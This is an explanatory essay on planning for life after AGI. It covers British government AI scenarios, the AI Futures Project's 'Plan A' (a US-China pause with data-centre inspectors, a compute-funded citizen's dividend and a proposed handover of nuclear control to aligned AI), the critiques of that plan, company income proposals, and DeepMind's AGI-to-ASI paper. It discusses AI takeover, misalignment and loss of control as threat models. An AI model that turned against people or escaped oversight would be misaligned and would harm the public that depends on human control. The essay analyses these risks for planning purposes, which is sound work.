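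The economics of the two scenarios fit together less well. In both, half of the displaced workers fail to find new jobs and Americans control the leading AI, yet British growth falls in Transformation Economy and reaches the rates of the post-war boom in Take-Off. The office attributes the growth in Take-Off to spending by the rich and a boom in investment, some of it in British data centres, which make up for what workers no longer spend. That could be right, but a Treasury official who used the scenarios to plan for tax revenue would get very different answers depending on this assumption.

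### How the scenarios have changed, and what officials do with them

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The team began with five questions and two extreme answers to each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
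| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | More attention to new products built on existing AI |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1, and more about the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Security lowered from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | New story, with the old one's themes moved to Take-Off |

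British officials were considering both mass job losses and misaligned AI by 2030 more than a year before the company leaders' forecasts of early 2025. In the update, the office made job displacement a separate question and combined two older misalignment scenarios into one that describes the danger more clearly, without favouring either threat model. The outside advisers and reviewers included people who had worked on life after AGI in 2025, among them the economist Anton Korinek, Google DeepMind's Shane Legg and Danny Buerkli of the Windfall Trust.

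The main use of the scenarios is "stress testing", in which officials ask how a policy would perform in each one. For example, a department's plan to retrain 100,000 office workers for other office jobs might work in Augmented Growth, where firms hire people to install and oversee AI, but would mostly fail in Transformation Economy, where the new jobs need physical skill or human contact. The department could make the plan more robust by adding courses in care work and construction, without knowing which scenario was more likely.

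The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own work. It assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only the last three scenarios. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each would mean for patients and staff, and whether Britain would build its own AI or depend on foreign suppliers. The published case study describes the method but doesn't mention any resulting policy changes.

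### Plan A and the society it describes

*AI 2027* ended with either human extinction or a small committee in control of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project spent much of the following year on a better ending, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it published in July 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland are among the six named authors. According to the announcement post, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

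Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments should buy time by banning rapid, automated AI research. AI companies should publish how they train their models. Many companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. If the agreement fails, it should be possible to undo the growth in computing power under it. Inspectors and monitoring equipment in data centres would let each country check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

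| When | What happens in Plan A |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China begin to put an agreement in place |
| 2033 | Americans start to receive a citizen's dividend of $25,000 a year |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million a year |
| Mid-2030s | Countries pause at AI that matches the best human experts |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work |
| About 2040 | AI takes over some powers of the state, and superintelligence follows |

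Governments cap how much computing power the world can add each year and pay the dividend to citizens from the proceeds of trading within that cap. *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander's summary, explains that the dividend is tied to computing power because the prices of most other things collapse. For about 340 million Americans, the first payment would cost roughly $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of current US GDP.

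The later figure is harder to follow because the dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while a cap of one doubling a year would let computing power grow only fourfold. If the cap applies throughout, most of the increase must come from giving citizens a larger share or from the way the model adjusts for falling prices.

Plan A tries to limit concentrated power mainly by preventing a monopoly. If a dozen companies in several countries have similar AI, none can dictate to the rest. Public training records would let outsiders check what values a company had given its models. The dividend would spread financial power, and honest AI advisers would help voters notice when somebody was trying to disempower them. The plan also calls for limits on extremely persuasive AI.

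Kokotajlo doesn't think this would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He claims that power would be less concentrated than under the alternatives he has considered, but he doesn't claim it would be less concentrated than today. Some of the technology could also make matters worse. In the scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors and voters demand that politicians use them, but a ruler could use them to find disloyal officials.

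In the last and most radical step, once researchers are very confident that AI is aligned, governments hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and parliaments still set policy, but AI controls the nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AI could then wait as long as it thought necessary before building superintelligence, perhaps until 2100. People would be choosing to give up some of the control that Kulveit and colleagues fear humanity will lose by accident. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause would continue without a handover.

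### Objections to Plan A

In Plan A, the economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or 70% a year on average. If growth stayed at 3% a year, as most economists expect, the economy would be only 34% larger after ten years. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and even that is well above most economists' estimates. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, AI Futures Project calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and notes that its members aren't economists. It still expects explosive growth because superhuman AI could do the work that now limits growth.

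Mowshowitz collected many of the other objections in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*. He thinks slower growth would change the plan's recommendations very little. This seems right for the agreement with China, but not for the dividend. In the British government's Transformation Economy scenario, people lose their jobs while growth falls, so a dividend that relied on explosive growth would be smallest when people most needed it.

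Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* gives reasons to doubt that governments would keep paying. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* offers some reassurance, noting that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. Taxpayers accept this partly because everyone else has to pay too. But today's pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. When only 8% of people work and a few companies own the machines, taxpayers may have no such connection to the people they support.

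Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan, complained of "selective optimism" because America makes wise choices in the story while other countries behave realistically. Readers therefore can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are forecasts. The writers answered with a supplement that separates the two. Ngo would also prefer a slower handover to AI, and Mowshowitz says the writers would too. One of the writers conceded in a discussion of *AI 2040* that making AI wise enough about philosophy "may be very difficult and not happen by default", and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. This is a serious gap, because the plan would let AI help decide what the future is for.

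China might not agree to the deal. One critic expected it to accept equality with the United States but not a treaty that made America's lead permanent. In the scenario, America keeps its advantage in computing power but gives up its lead in algorithms, because all research becomes public. Kokotajlo regards giving up that lead as a real concession and says the two sides could bargain over the details. A reader of the announcement suggested that if voters come to fear AI companies, an American president might nationalise them, as the country once banned alcohol. Nationalisation would undermine the plan, which relies on many competing firms. The British Take-Off scenario includes a partial nationalisation.

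Others objected that the rules would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that they would mainly cover specialised AI chips, which cost around $40,000 each, not phones or laptops. This answers the worry about chips, but Kokotajlo also wants AI auditors that could search someone's private data for signs of terrorism, report only the answer and then delete themselves. He argues that this would reveal less than current surveillance does, though it would still depend on the government following the rules.

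Some critics want a complete halt instead, which AI Futures Project says might even be better. It prefers Plan A mainly because agreements don't last. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If the next president cancelled a halt, the world would be no better prepared, whereas Plan A uses the time to make progress. Tom Davidson pointed out that Plan A also lets the world accumulate computing power, which he called "dry tinder". If the agreement failed, companies could use all of it to race. The plan therefore calls for destroying the newer data centres if that happens, but critics can reasonably doubt that governments would destroy so much wealth during a crisis.

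The plan's writers give it a 5% to 20% chance of happening in some form. If governments adopt it, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, and someone from the project put the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%. If both estimates are right, the chance of catastrophe after a failed deal is at most 30%. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, so the two estimates are consistent with that view only if even a failed agreement made the world much safer.

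He ranks loss of control first among the problems superintelligence would cause, concentration of power second, and job loss fourth. He expects superintelligence within a few years and is no less worried about takeover as a result, but writing a plan also required him to decide who would get paid.

### Company proposals on work and income

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* treats AI that escapes control, misuse by terrorists or dictators, and economic disruption as separate dangers. For people who lose their jobs, he suggests that employers find them new work where possible, that the rich give away more of their wealth, and that governments tax the gains more progressively. The first two suggestions depend on the goodwill of those who would profit most from AI.

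OpenAI went further in April with a short paper on preparing for superintelligence, summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). It proposed a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would invest in AI firms and other businesses that use the technology, and send the returns to citizens. Taxes would shift from payrolls to capital gains and company profits, because American pensions rely on payroll taxes that automation could shrink. The paper also suggested taxing automated labour and trying out a 32-hour working week, which The Decoder reported would involve no loss of pay.

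The most practical idea is a safety net that adjusts automatically. Congress would set thresholds in advance, such as a number of jobs lost to AI. If a threshold were passed, unemployment benefits and insurance against lower wages would rise, then fall again once conditions improved. Legislators who expect AGI in 2028 and those who expect it in 2060 could both vote for this, because it costs little until the job losses happen. However, job losses to AI are hard to measure, because a firm that stops hiring graduates dismisses nobody, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The safety net also does nothing about an AI takeover, which in *AI 2027* comes before the worst unemployment.

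OpenAI has an interest in how governments respond to AI, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the paper. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that the proposals included building the electricity grid faster, which would help the company directly. But they also included a tax on automated labour, which would raise the price of what OpenAI sells, so self-interest can't explain all of them. Altman described the paper as a starting point for debate.

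### Research on what comes after AGI

Google DeepMind's main contribution was a technical paper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, which it defines as being more capable than large organisations of people. AI could get there through more computing power, new methods, large groups of cooperating AIs, or self-improvement. The paper sets aside the question of when AGI will arrive.

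Their most useful calculation for social planning does not depend on further breakthroughs. They assume that the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold each year, which they consider conservative. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years and under $1,000 in ten. Work that only a few companies can now afford to give to AI would become cheap, even if the best models stopped improving. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization". It should help spread today's abilities widely, but in a contest such as cyber-defence, whoever had the newest and most expensive AI might still win.

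Genewein and colleagues also suggest that AGI may bring a series of upheavals instead of one. A government that designed a tax system for the first might have to redesign it a few years later. They leave the effects on work, politics and personal freedom for others to study, but discuss whether societies might slow AI down. They describe international agreement on common rules as "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target", since countries that adopt powerful technology tend to outcompete those that don't. Allan Dafoe, a co-author, had worked on this argument about competition with Morgan MacInnes, who presented it at the Vancouver workshop in 2025. It is one of the stronger arguments against expecting Plan A to happen. Researchers held more workshops in 2026, in Berkeley and at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

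### What had become binding by December 2026

By early December, none of these proposals appears to have become a law or a treaty. *AI Scenarios 2030* carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy, and the Government Office for Science can only encourage departments to use it. The United States and China had not made the agreement that Plan A depends on. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund, new taxes and automatic benefits would need legislation that Congress had not passed.

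Alexander had expected something like this. He defends Plan A with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Yelizarova applied the same reasoning to the Windfall Trust. This strategy suits cash payments better than Plan A. A government can start sending people money within weeks, as several did during Covid, but Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop, so that work would have to begin before the crisis.
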